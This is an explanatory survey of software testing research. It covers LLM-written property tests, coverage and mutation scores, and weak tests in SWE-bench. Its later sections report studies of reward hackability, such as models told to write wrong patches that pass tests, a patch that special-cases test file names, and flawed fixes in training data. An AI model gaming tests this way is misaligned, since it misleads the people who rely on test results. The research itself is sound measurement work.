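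### Sixteen faulty solutions

Property tests and example tests are hard to compare because the result depends on who writes them. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, write both kinds. They ran the larger test suites from EvalPlus on HumanEval's original reference solutions, and 21 solutions failed. They kept the 16 with faults in unusual cases or in speed and dropped the other five because their specifications were unclear.

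The property tests and the example tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faults (69%). Both exposed the same nine faults, so together they exposed 13 (81%). With only 16 problems, a result of 11 out of 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 89%, and the researchers found no significant difference between the methods. They didn't check whether adding a second batch of the same kind of test would have raised the rate as much as combining the two kinds did.

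The individual cases are more informative:

| What the program does | Fault | Property tests | Example tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes Fibonacci numbers | Too slow for large inputs | Found it, trying inputs up to 100 | Missed it, trying inputs up to 35 |
| Checks the case of a dictionary's keys | Skips keys after the second | Found it | Missed it |
| Replaces spaces with underscores | Turns two spaces at the end into one underscore | Missed it, never drawing such a text | Found it |
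| Returns one of two values, depending on whether n is prime | Wrong when n is zero or negative | Missed it, drawing only n of 1 or more | Found it |
| Computes 2^n modulo p | Wrong when n is 0 and p is 1 | Missed it | Missed it |

The Fibonacci property checked only that the result was not negative, so almost any wrong answer would pass. It still exposed the fault because the generator tried larger numbers and the program ran out of time. In the prime-number problem, no run exposed the fault because of a single limit in the generator.

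Before scoring, Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of the 146 property tests and 48 of the 468 example tests because they were incorrect. In ordinary use, someone would have to find the incorrect tests first. The lower error rate among property tests is some evidence that models can state a general rule correctly more easily than a specific expected answer, at least on short problems like these.

### Properties written by language models

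Models did much worse on real libraries a few years ago. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro write property-based tests for 40 functions from ten Python libraries, using the functions' documentation. They ran each test 1,000 times on the real library and counted it correct only if it never failed. In the best method, GPT-4 listed the properties first and then wrote a test for each one, but only 306 of its 733 tests (42%) were correct.

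Many of the wrong properties were nearly right. One test of a function that finds cycles in a network assumed that a network without a cycle has fewer links than nodes. That is true if links work in both directions, but not if they are one-way. For example, the three one-way links A to B, B to C and A to C connect three nodes without forming a cycle. Another test, for calendar weeks, did not account for the first days of January sometimes belonging to the last week of the previous year.

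Correct tests could also be too weak. Vikram and colleagues used GPT-4 to write altered versions of the library functions, each breaking one documented property. With five attempts per function, the best method produced a correct test that detected the change for only 20.5% of the 200 documented properties. They assumed the libraries were right, so a test that exposed a real bug would have counted as incorrect.

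Two years later, Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads the code, runs its own tests and revises any test whose failure looks like a false alarm. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 bug reports for 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them, sampled from the 80% the model ranked highest, and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs and 16 worth reporting. One was in the numerical library NumPy, where a function for drawing non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. NumPy's developers accepted a fix. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, so the 56% is uncertain.

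Such reports can't show how many bugs the agent missed. Jing and colleagues measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that the libraries' own tests didn't catch and that generic random inputs rarely trigger. Agents had to work out the right behaviour from the documentation. When told to write property tests, eight models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately, found 81.2%, but without those instructions it stopped after exposing a single bug. Property tests could catch every planted bug, so the rate for ordinary bugs is probably lower.

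People don't always write strong properties either. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), human-written properties for a library of blockchain programs caught an average of 31.7% of planted faults. Jing and colleagues used different programs and faults, so the two rates don't show that models write better properties than people.

### Compilers, databases and other large programs

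Those studies of libraries tested Python functions that take ordinary Python values. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tested ten programs, most of which take text in their own language: two compilers, two databases, two Unix programs, two deep learning libraries and two engines that run language models. They ran the agent from Maaz and colleagues with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and gave it a small piece of code that started each program where necessary and returned its output. The agent wrote the properties and generators.

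One test checked cronie, a job scheduler, against its manual. An entry of `*/2` for the day of the week means every second day, starting with Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the scheduling rules, and the test compared the model's times with those cronie listed. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday, which the rule excludes. When given an empty string, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned a missing value instead of the empty string. The developers fixed that bug the next day.

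Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs. By the time of the study, developers had confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet responded to the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The remaining 65 were new and were spread across all ten programs. Only 24 of the 180 bugs made a program crash, hang or stop with an error, while the other 156 produced wrong results.

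The rejection rate is low because the bugs were heavily filtered before being reported. A language model discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug. In a separate, unfiltered sample of 30 distinct test failures, only nine (30%) were real. With the tool from Vikram and colleagues, using the same new model, four of 30 failures (13%) were real. The samples are too small to show that one tool was better, but false alarms remain common with both. Later models and agents find real bugs in mature software, but somebody still has to check most of what they report.

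Naziri and colleagues compared the agent's tests with specialised fuzzers by running each tool for 12 hours. The fuzzers were MetaMut and GrayC for compilers, SQLancer for PostgreSQL, and FlashFuzz and Centaur for the deep learning library PyTorch.

| Program | Code branches reached, relative to the best fuzzer | Crashes found by fuzzers | Crashes found by property tests | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
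| GCC and Clang compilers | 73% to 79% | MetaMut 23, GrayC 4 | 4 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL database | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch | About 110% | FlashFuzz 1, Centaur 0 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison of branch coverage favours the fuzzers on the compilers and PostgreSQL, because they tested the whole program while the agent tested only 30 features of each. On PyTorch, every tool tested the same 50 functions. Each tool ran only once, so small differences mean little.

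The property tests found four compiler crashes, none of which matched a crash from the fuzzers. One came from a test of a Clang setting that changes how a program passes values to a function. The test compiled the same function with and without the setting and compared the results, and Clang crashed when one of the values was a particular type of decimal number. The fuzzers found many more crashes, but they would have missed most of the wrong results that the agent reported, because MetaMut and GrayC look only for crashes and SQLancer adds only a check of one fixed relation between database queries. Naziri and colleagues suggest giving fuzzers properties that a language model takes from the documentation.

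The agent's generators also excluded some inputs that could expose bugs. One PostgreSQL test discarded every query that the database rejected, so it could not catch the database wrongly rejecting a valid query. While writing tests for a PyTorch function that rearranges arrays, the agent found and reported a failure on calls with no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so rerunning that test alone would not have revealed the bug.

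## Coverage and mutation testing: measuring the test suite itself

Handwritten tests and test generators can both miss important inputs, so testers need to measure the test suite as well as the program. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Mutation testing adds small faults to the code and counts how many the tests catch.

### Line and branch coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during testing, so full branch coverage requires each `if` condition to be true at least once and false at least once. Low coverage is a clear warning, since no test can expose a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are thorough.

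The body of `right` has two lines and no `if`, so any single test reaches 100% on both measures. The four handwritten tests reach 100% even though none of them uses two negative numbers. They also reach 100% on `two_largest`, the program that fails on 46% of lists of three.

The figures change if the programmer writes the same algorithm with an `if`:

```python
def with_branch(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
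    top = s[-1] * s[-2]
    bottom = s[0] * s[1]
    if bottom > top:
        return bottom
    return top
```

In all four tests `bottom` is no larger than `top`, so `return bottom` never runs. Line coverage falls to five lines out of six (83%) and branch coverage to 50%. A tester who sees this can work out that only lists with at least two negative numbers would reach `return bottom`.

Coverage gives no such hint for `two_largest`, because the function has no line for that case. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. If the four tests ran `right` and never checked the answers, coverage would still be 100%.

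### Mutation testing step by step

Mutation testing asks whether the tests would notice if the code were wrong:

1. Start with a program that passes all its tests.
2. Make many copies, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a missing statement. These copies are the mutants.
3. Run the test suite on each mutant.
4. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the mutant, or "killed" it. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
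5. Divide the number of detected mutants by the total to get the mutation score.
6. For each survivor, look for an input on which it differs from the original program, and add a test for it.

Here are eight mutants of `right` and what the four handwritten tests make of them:

| Mutant | What the program now does | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns the smaller of the two products | Detected: 6 for [3, 5, 2] |
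| 2 | Adds the two largest numbers | Detected: 8 for [3, 5, 2] |
| 3 | Adds the two smallest numbers | Detected: 2 for [1, 1] |
| 4 | Drops the two largest numbers | Detected: 6 for [3, 5, 2] |
| 5 | Drops the two smallest numbers | Survives |
| 6 | Squares the smallest number | Survives |
| 7 | Does not sort the list | Survives |
| 8 | Sorts the list in descending order | Survives |

Mutant 5 is `two_largest` itself. Detecting it requires a list whose answer comes from the two smallest numbers, which the suite lacks. Adding a test that expects 90 for [-10, -9, 1] detects both mutant 5, which returns -9, and mutant 6, which returns 100.

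Mutant 7 reveals a gap that is harder to see by reading the tests. It skips the sorting step, so it multiplies the first two numbers and the last two in the order given, then returns the larger product. In all four lists, the correct pair is either the first two numbers or the last two, as it is in [-10, -9, 1]. A sixth test, requiring 15 for [5, 2, 3], detects the mutant, which returns 10.

Similar gaps appear in tests that language models write. For one Java problem, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, found that model-written tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but detected only 4% of the mutants. They illustrate the cause with a date-checking function that rejects a day if `day < 1`. A mutant with `day <= 1` wrongly rejects the first of the month. The models tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and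 days in the middle of the month, which both accept, but few tests tried the first. When Wang, Xu and colleagues showed a model which mutants had survived and asked for tests to detect them, its suites reached mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of Java problems.

The method depends on step 1. Suppose the programmer has written `two_largest` and believes it is right. Five obvious mutations are adding instead of multiplying, multiplying the second largest number by the smallest, squaring the largest, sorting in descending order, and not sorting at all. The test [3, 5, 2] detects all five, so the mutation score is 100% even though the program fails on nearly half its inputs. The score measures how well the test detects changes to `two_largest`, and none of those changes adds the case the programmer forgot.

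### Equivalent mutants and cost

Unlike the other survivors, mutant 8 is not a fault, so no test can detect it. It sorts in descending order, which puts the two largest numbers at the front and the two smallest at the back. The program then computes the same two products in the opposite order and returns the larger one, so its answer never changes. Testers call this an equivalent mutant.

The four tests score 4 out of 8, or 50%, with the equivalent mutant counted, and 4 out of 7, or 57%, without it. The two extra tests raise the second score to 100%. Definitions of the score differ on whether to count equivalent mutants, and leaving them out requires finding them first. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same, so somebody has to read the surviving mutants. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5%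 to 20% of mutants are equivalent.

Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. If a project has 10,000 mutants and its suite takes a minute, running the whole suite on every mutant takes about a week. Tools save time by stopping at the first failing test and by skipping tests that never reach the changed line. Even so, Kiele and colleagues call it generally infeasible to calculate a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code. Many of the mutants would also be useless, because almost any test detects them.

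### Whether small faults stand for real ones

Real bugs are often larger than a changed symbol. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave the usual justification for testing with small changes. They assumed that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. They also proposed a coupling effect, which *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) restates as a basic hypothesis of mutation testing: tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple errors will also detect more complex ones.

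The largest-product task shows that the coupling effect can fail. The six tests detect every mutant in the table that any test could detect, yet they accept the narrow fix from earlier, which still returns -9 for [1, -10, -9]. If the tester had chosen that list instead of [-10, -9, 1], the suite would have detected the same mutants and also the narrow fix. The coupling effect is therefore a claim about what usually happens, and it needs evidence from real bugs.

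*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. With both developer-written and automatically generated tests, suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults. The relationship was statistically significant and held independently of coverage. This supports using mutants in place of real faults on average, but a statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to judge a particular suite.

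### What the scores predict

A good score is useful to a tester only if suites with better scores find more bugs, and suite size can create a misleading link between scores and bugs found. A suite of 100 tests usually runs more code and finds more faults than a suite of ten from the same project, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if neither reflected the quality of the tests.

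Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether suite size affects the correlation between coverage and effectiveness. They drew suites of set sizes from the tests of large Java projects and measured effectiveness by the share of mutants detected. The correlation was moderate to high when they ignored size, but typically low to moderate among suites of the same size. They concluded that it is not generally safe to assume a suite with higher coverage is more effective. Papadakis and colleagues later reported that the correlation between mutation scores and real bug detection drops similarly when suite size is held constant.

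Both studies dealt mainly with tests that people wrote. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analyses on 101,123 tests by 11 language models. They asked each model for two test suites for each of 318 Java methods with known bugs, one based on the buggy method and one on the repaired method. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one. Some models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 13 settings.

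The table gives the correlation between each score and the share of bugs detected, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen call anything below 0.4 weak.

| Suites compared | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the 13 settings | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with ten tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Suites by the same model | Usually below 0.2 | Weak |
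| Suites written from the buggy method | Weak | Not applicable |

Models whose test suites have higher average branch coverage also tend to find more bugs. The correlation is 0.86, which with 13 data points is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96. But a developer usually has suites from one model and wants to know whether they are good enough, and the scores give very little information about that.

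In this study, the number of tests hardly mattered. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen suggest this is because each suite was written for a single method, so a longer suite often meant the method had more behaviour to check. The earlier studies drew tests from a whole project, where every extra test adds something.

The last row of the table matters most for code that may already be wrong. One method in the study should return true when it compares the text "abc" with another Java object containing the same letters, but the buggy version returns false. Given that version, a model wrote a test that requires false. The test runs the faulty line and raises coverage, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. A mutation score can't reveal the bug either, because step 1 requires the tests to pass on the starting program, which excludes any test that exposes its bug.

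### Faults in code that models write

The older evidence also comes from human mistakes. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined what happens when models write both the programs and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 programs for four sets of Python problems, some from descriptions with deliberate gaps or contradictions. Reference solutions showed that 73,785 were faulty.

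Most of those faults were easy to catch, so the researchers kept only those that fewer than a quarter of their comparison tests exposed. They then took the hardest to catch for each model and problem, which left 6,066 faults. For each of these, a model wrote a pool of tests. The researchers drew tests from the pool at random, keeping each one that raised the chosen score, until the selection scored as high as the whole pool.

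Hamidi and colleagues say a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, and detects the fault only if its check also catches the difference. Suites chosen for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen for mutation score 32.2%, but all three kinds detected only about 1% to 2%. The tests often reached the fault but had the wrong expected answer.

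To correct the answers, the researchers gave a model the triggering inputs and the problem description, but not the faulty code, and asked it to write new checks. For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection across the 20 combinations of model and problem set rose from about 2% to about 8%. The best combination reached 28.6%, and only one other exceeded 14%.

Hamidi and colleagues summarise this as detecting at most about 30% of faults, but they had chosen those faults for being hard, so the limit doesn't apply to the much larger number of easy ones. Detection did not change at all for suites chosen by line or branch coverage, which they attribute to only the checks having changed. But only the checks changed in the mutation suites too, so this doesn't explain why the results differ.

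The larger gap is between the roughly one third of faults that were triggered and the 2% that were detected. Most of the missed faults in that gap needed a better oracle rather than the extra inputs that better coverage would supply.

### Mutants that have seen the tests

Ordinary mutation tools change code without using any information about what the tests check, so most of their mutants are too easy to catch. Kiele and colleagues gave models the problem, the reference solution and the tests, then asked for a subtly faulty version that would pass every test but fail on other valid inputs. They used problems from HumanEval and MBPP, and checked with the larger EvalPlus suites whether each surviving mutant was wrong. Each model made one attempt per problem and could not run its code.

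| Source of the mutants | HumanEval: passes the tests but is wrong | MBPP: passes the tests but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The other four models also did better when given the tests, though GPT-4.1 Mini reached only 31.7% on HumanEval. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed up to two more attempts with feedback on what had gone wrong, its HumanEval figure rose to 98.2%. Feedback helped far more when the model had not been given the tests initially, raising its figure from 12.2% to 83.5%. Its failures then gave it information about the tests, as in the searches described earlier.

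These figures show how little a few visible tests constrain an author who wants to evade them. On HumanEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually work out, without running any code, a wrong program that passed the visible tests. The figures do not estimate how often a model overfits when it tries to solve the task, because the prompt asked for a wrong program.

The mutants were not especially subtle, and a typical one failed between 10% and 30% of the EvalPlus tests, much like mutants from models that had not seen the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65 mutants that survived both suites. One of the researchers read them and judged 49 to be genuine faults, nine to be equivalent and seven to depend on an unclear problem description. One of the 49 concerned a problem that asks how often one text occurs inside another, and neither suite tries an empty text. Anybody can check the researcher's judgements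 by running the cases.

Seeing the tests also saved time. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6 seconds per confirmed fault on HumanEval, while mutmut took 54.0 because it spent most of its time on mutants that crashed or that the original tests caught.

### ACH at Meta

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that generates tests for a chosen kind of bug. An engineer describes the bugs of concern, which in this study were earlier privacy bugs. A language model writes a similar bug into a class of the company's Android code, and ACH keeps the mutant if it builds and the existing tests pass. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant is equivalent to the original, and to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. From 10,795 classes, ACH made 9,095 mutants, judged 4,660 of them not equivalent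 to the original code, and produced 571 tests. A rule that required tests to raise line coverage would have discarded 277 of those tests. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. ACH assumes that the current code is correct, so its tests can catch privacy bugs introduced later but not ones already there.

Planted faults can also show who should write the tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had coding agents build and test software, then planted 46 faults in three services. The agents' programs were correct before this, but their tests missed some of the planted faults. A model that started from a fresh conversation, without the builder's reasoning or tests, detected more of them, though its tests occasionally required a wrong answer. Using a model from a different company brought no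 further gain. Three services are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### SWE-ABS

SWE-bench Verified needs stronger tests because agents' scores on it depend entirely on the test suites of its 500 tasks. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-ABS* that these tests are weak because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, not to tell right from wrong among thousands of other patches.

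Their method combines coverage and mutation testing. The first stage finds code that the tests don't run:

1. A language model reads the issue, the developers' patch and the tests that came with it, and writes more tests.
2. A second prompt looks for tests that depend on details of the developers' patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. The method keeps only tests that the developers' patch passes.
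3. An analysis of the code finds the lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them, within the same function or class.
4. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

The second stage looks for faults in code that the tests do run:

1. A model rewrites the developers' patch with a subtle fault, aiming for a version that still passes the original tests.
2. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the developers' patch.
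3. If a mutant is wrong but passes the new suite, the model writes a test to detect it.
4. If a mutant is equivalent but fails, some test is too strict, and the model loosens it.

The last step uses equivalent mutants, normally a nuisance, to find false rejections.

One example of the kind of gap this finds comes from a Django issue about changing how Django passes the password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new code has to put the password in an environment variable, which must be text, so the developers' patch converts the password with `str()`. The original test used only a text password, and 25 of the agents' patches passed it without doing the conversion. They fail the new test, which uses a password that is not text. Both tests run the same line, so line coverage alone would not have shown that the new test was needed.

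Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to patches by the 30 leading agents on the benchmark's public ranking. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the new suites rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The average agent's score fell by 14.56 points. The first four agents fared as follows:

| Agent | Original tests | New tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
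| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |

In a later talk, Yu, Cao and colleagues reported that the method strengthened the test suites of 251 of the 500 tasks and that all 30 agents changed rank. They also reported that the coverage step raised the number of strengthened tasks from 190 to 198, and the mutants then raised it to 251. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to add tests, had strengthened 10.

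Only ten tasks separated the first four agents at the start, so small differences in how many patches each one lost were enough to reorder them. The old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82. The fall in scores matters more than the changes in rank, since it was large for every agent in the table.

How much of that fall reflects wrong patches depends on how accurate the new tests are. Models wrote the tests and voted on which mutants were equivalent, with the developers' patch as the standard of correctness. The password example is therefore debatable, since the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that are not text. Yu, Cao and colleagues also classified a sample of 100 rejected patches. In 46 the logic was wrong, 29 fixed only part of the problem, 13 confused types of data and 12 failed at boundaries such as empty input. There is no category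 for correct patches that the new tests rejected by mistake, so the breakdown can't show how often that happened.

The method also worked on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several languages. It strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%), and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. This shows that harder tasks can also have weak tests. The higher rate does not show that Pro's tests are weaker than Verified's, because the researchers drew the 150 from tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved, while the 251 came from the whole of SWE-bench Verified.

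## Accepted patches that do not fix the issue

The SWE-ABS tests rejected a fifth of leading agents' accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, but models wrote those tests, and some of the rejections were probably mistakes. To find out how many accepted patches are wrong, researchers have compared them with the developers' own fixes and read the ones that behave differently. Some audits also look for correct patches that the tests reject.

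### How a task decides success

A SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a change that developers made to fix a reported problem. The agent gets the report, called the issue, and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, which the benchmark grades in four steps:

1. Apply the agent's patch to the old code.
2. Add the test changes from the developers' pull request.
3. Run the test files that the pull request changed.
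4. Accept the patch if all the listed tests pass.

Some of the listed tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. These "fail-to-pass" tests check that the patch solves the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch has not broken anything.

The agent never sees the benchmark's tests, so it usually can't fit its code to them. Wrong patches pass because the tests are weak, as the SWE-ABS results showed. The benchmark uses the developers' own fix as its reference solution.

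SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out vague issues and unfair tests, which left 500 tasks. SWE-bench Pro gives the agent a written list of requirements along with the issue.

### Running the accepted patches again

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues read one agent's accepted patches on the full SWE-bench and excluded those that had passed only because the tests were weak or because the solution had leaked to the agent, for instance through the issue text. The agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, according to *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The exclusions removed about two thirds of the accepted patches, but that figure combines both causes and comes from a single agent on the unscreened benchmark.

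SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so an accepted patch can break something that another file tests. To check for this, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on 877 accepted patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a failure only if the reference solution passed the same test.

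| Agent | Accepted patches | Fail the project's full tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. One was supposed to make Django encode session data in an older format. It passed the listed tests but failed an existing test of the function that decodes that format.

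The developers' tests can't catch everything, so the researchers also built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool. It finds functions that the developers' tests call and that lead to the changed code. It gives the agent's patch and the reference solution to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude tests that fail at random.

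PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong (28.6%) and four right, and could not decide on the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. One was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, where creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. The reference solution corrected the check. Another six of the 22 fixed only part of the problem.

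In a typical undecided case, saving a figure to a file failed in Matplotlib, a plotting library, because the figure's canvas could not be saved. The agent's patch left the canvas out and kept it empty after loading, while the reference solution made it available again. The issue doesn't specify which behavior users need.

Wang, Pradel and Liu extrapolated from the sample and estimated that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong, which had raised the agents' scores by about six points. That estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be about 31%, so the most important unknown is how to judge behavior that the issue does not specify.

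In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests from the issue, the code and the original tests. When the agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results, two researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate. One task required a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn to handle missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the remaining lists had different lengths, as they do when only x has a missing value.

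UTBoost found 36 tasks with weak tests, 23 in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some tasks in both. On those tasks, its new tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%). These percentages cover only the tasks with weak tests, so they overstate the rate for the whole benchmark. The SWE-ABS researchers credited UTBoost with strengthening only ten tasks, so the two teams must have counted differently.

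Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the grading program itself. It read the names of passing tests from a printed log and could record the wrong text when an entry ran over two lines. For one Django test, it stored "Regression for #9362" as the name. Errors like this affected 54% of the tasks in Verified. The researchers' fix and the new tests together exposed 345 wrong patches across the two benchmarks.

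### How much the tests allow

Those studies examined patches by agents that were trying to fix the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked how many tasks would accept a wrong patch from a model told to write one. This matters for training because developers also use tasks like these to reward models for passing tests.

The audit covers the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, except one whose reference solution did not pass in Rajan's setup. The remaining 49 come from two of the dataset's 12 projects. The attacking model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and proposed up to three patches per task.

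A patch that passes the tests may be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference solution, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model chose. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one of those inputs. One such patch for Django set certain security options only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

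| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted any patch | Accepted patch behaves differently | Differs on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 32 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference solution (average of three runs) | 24 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate more than doubles with a stronger attacker, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last column is safer to rely on, since a patch that differs somewhere the issue doesn't mention may be a valid alternative. A person who read the passing patches from Sonnet 4 put its rate at 16.3%, or eight tasks, but nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

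Rajan also checked whether ordinary agents score better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions, the agents' pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run was 28.6 points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because these were tasks the attacker could pass. Agents did modestly better on the hackable tasks than on other tasks the attacker could pass, and this difference was statistically significant only when Rajan pooled all three runs.

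### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan examined 5,016 agent runs that the SWE-smith project had released, to see what had gone wrong in practice. The project's developers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests, and had used the runs to train a coding model.

In these tasks, someone planted a bug in working code, and the reference solution removes it. Rajan took one run per task from 12 projects, left out patches identical to the reference solution, and got a clear result for 873 patches.

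| Check | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference solution on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 6.9% |

The model reviewer classified 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, such as a different order or format, 18 as unclear, and the other 60 as real errors. A second model, without access to the first verdicts, confirmed 56 of those 60 and added 32 more. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Both reviewers and the model that wrote the inputs come from the same company, and no person labelled any of the cases. The 12 projects were not a random sample.

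The confirmed cases include special-casing and ordinary omissions. One patch skipped only the path that the test checks. Another loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers, which split source code into words and symbols. A third dropped a login service's requirement that requests use an encrypted connection.

The same method gave 5.4% on a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% on a newer one from NVIDIA. The reviewing was stricter for the NVIDIA set, so the lower figure doesn't show that its data is cleaner.

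### Tests written to repair the tests

The obvious way to repair a hackable task is to add a test that catches the wrong patch, but the new test can itself be wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran each one on the reference solution. The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. The failures Rajan checked closely came from basic mistakes in the tests, such as importing from the wrong place or requiring the opposite of the documented behavior. These tests would have rejected correct patches if they had been added to a benchmark without this check.

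A repair test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. Rajan's original method used a model as a judge to decide whether a test failed on the wrong patch. Rajan later ran the tests, which settled 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, and only 31 of those claims were true. Even among tests that had passed on the reference solution, 16 of 42 such claims were false. In one set-up, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

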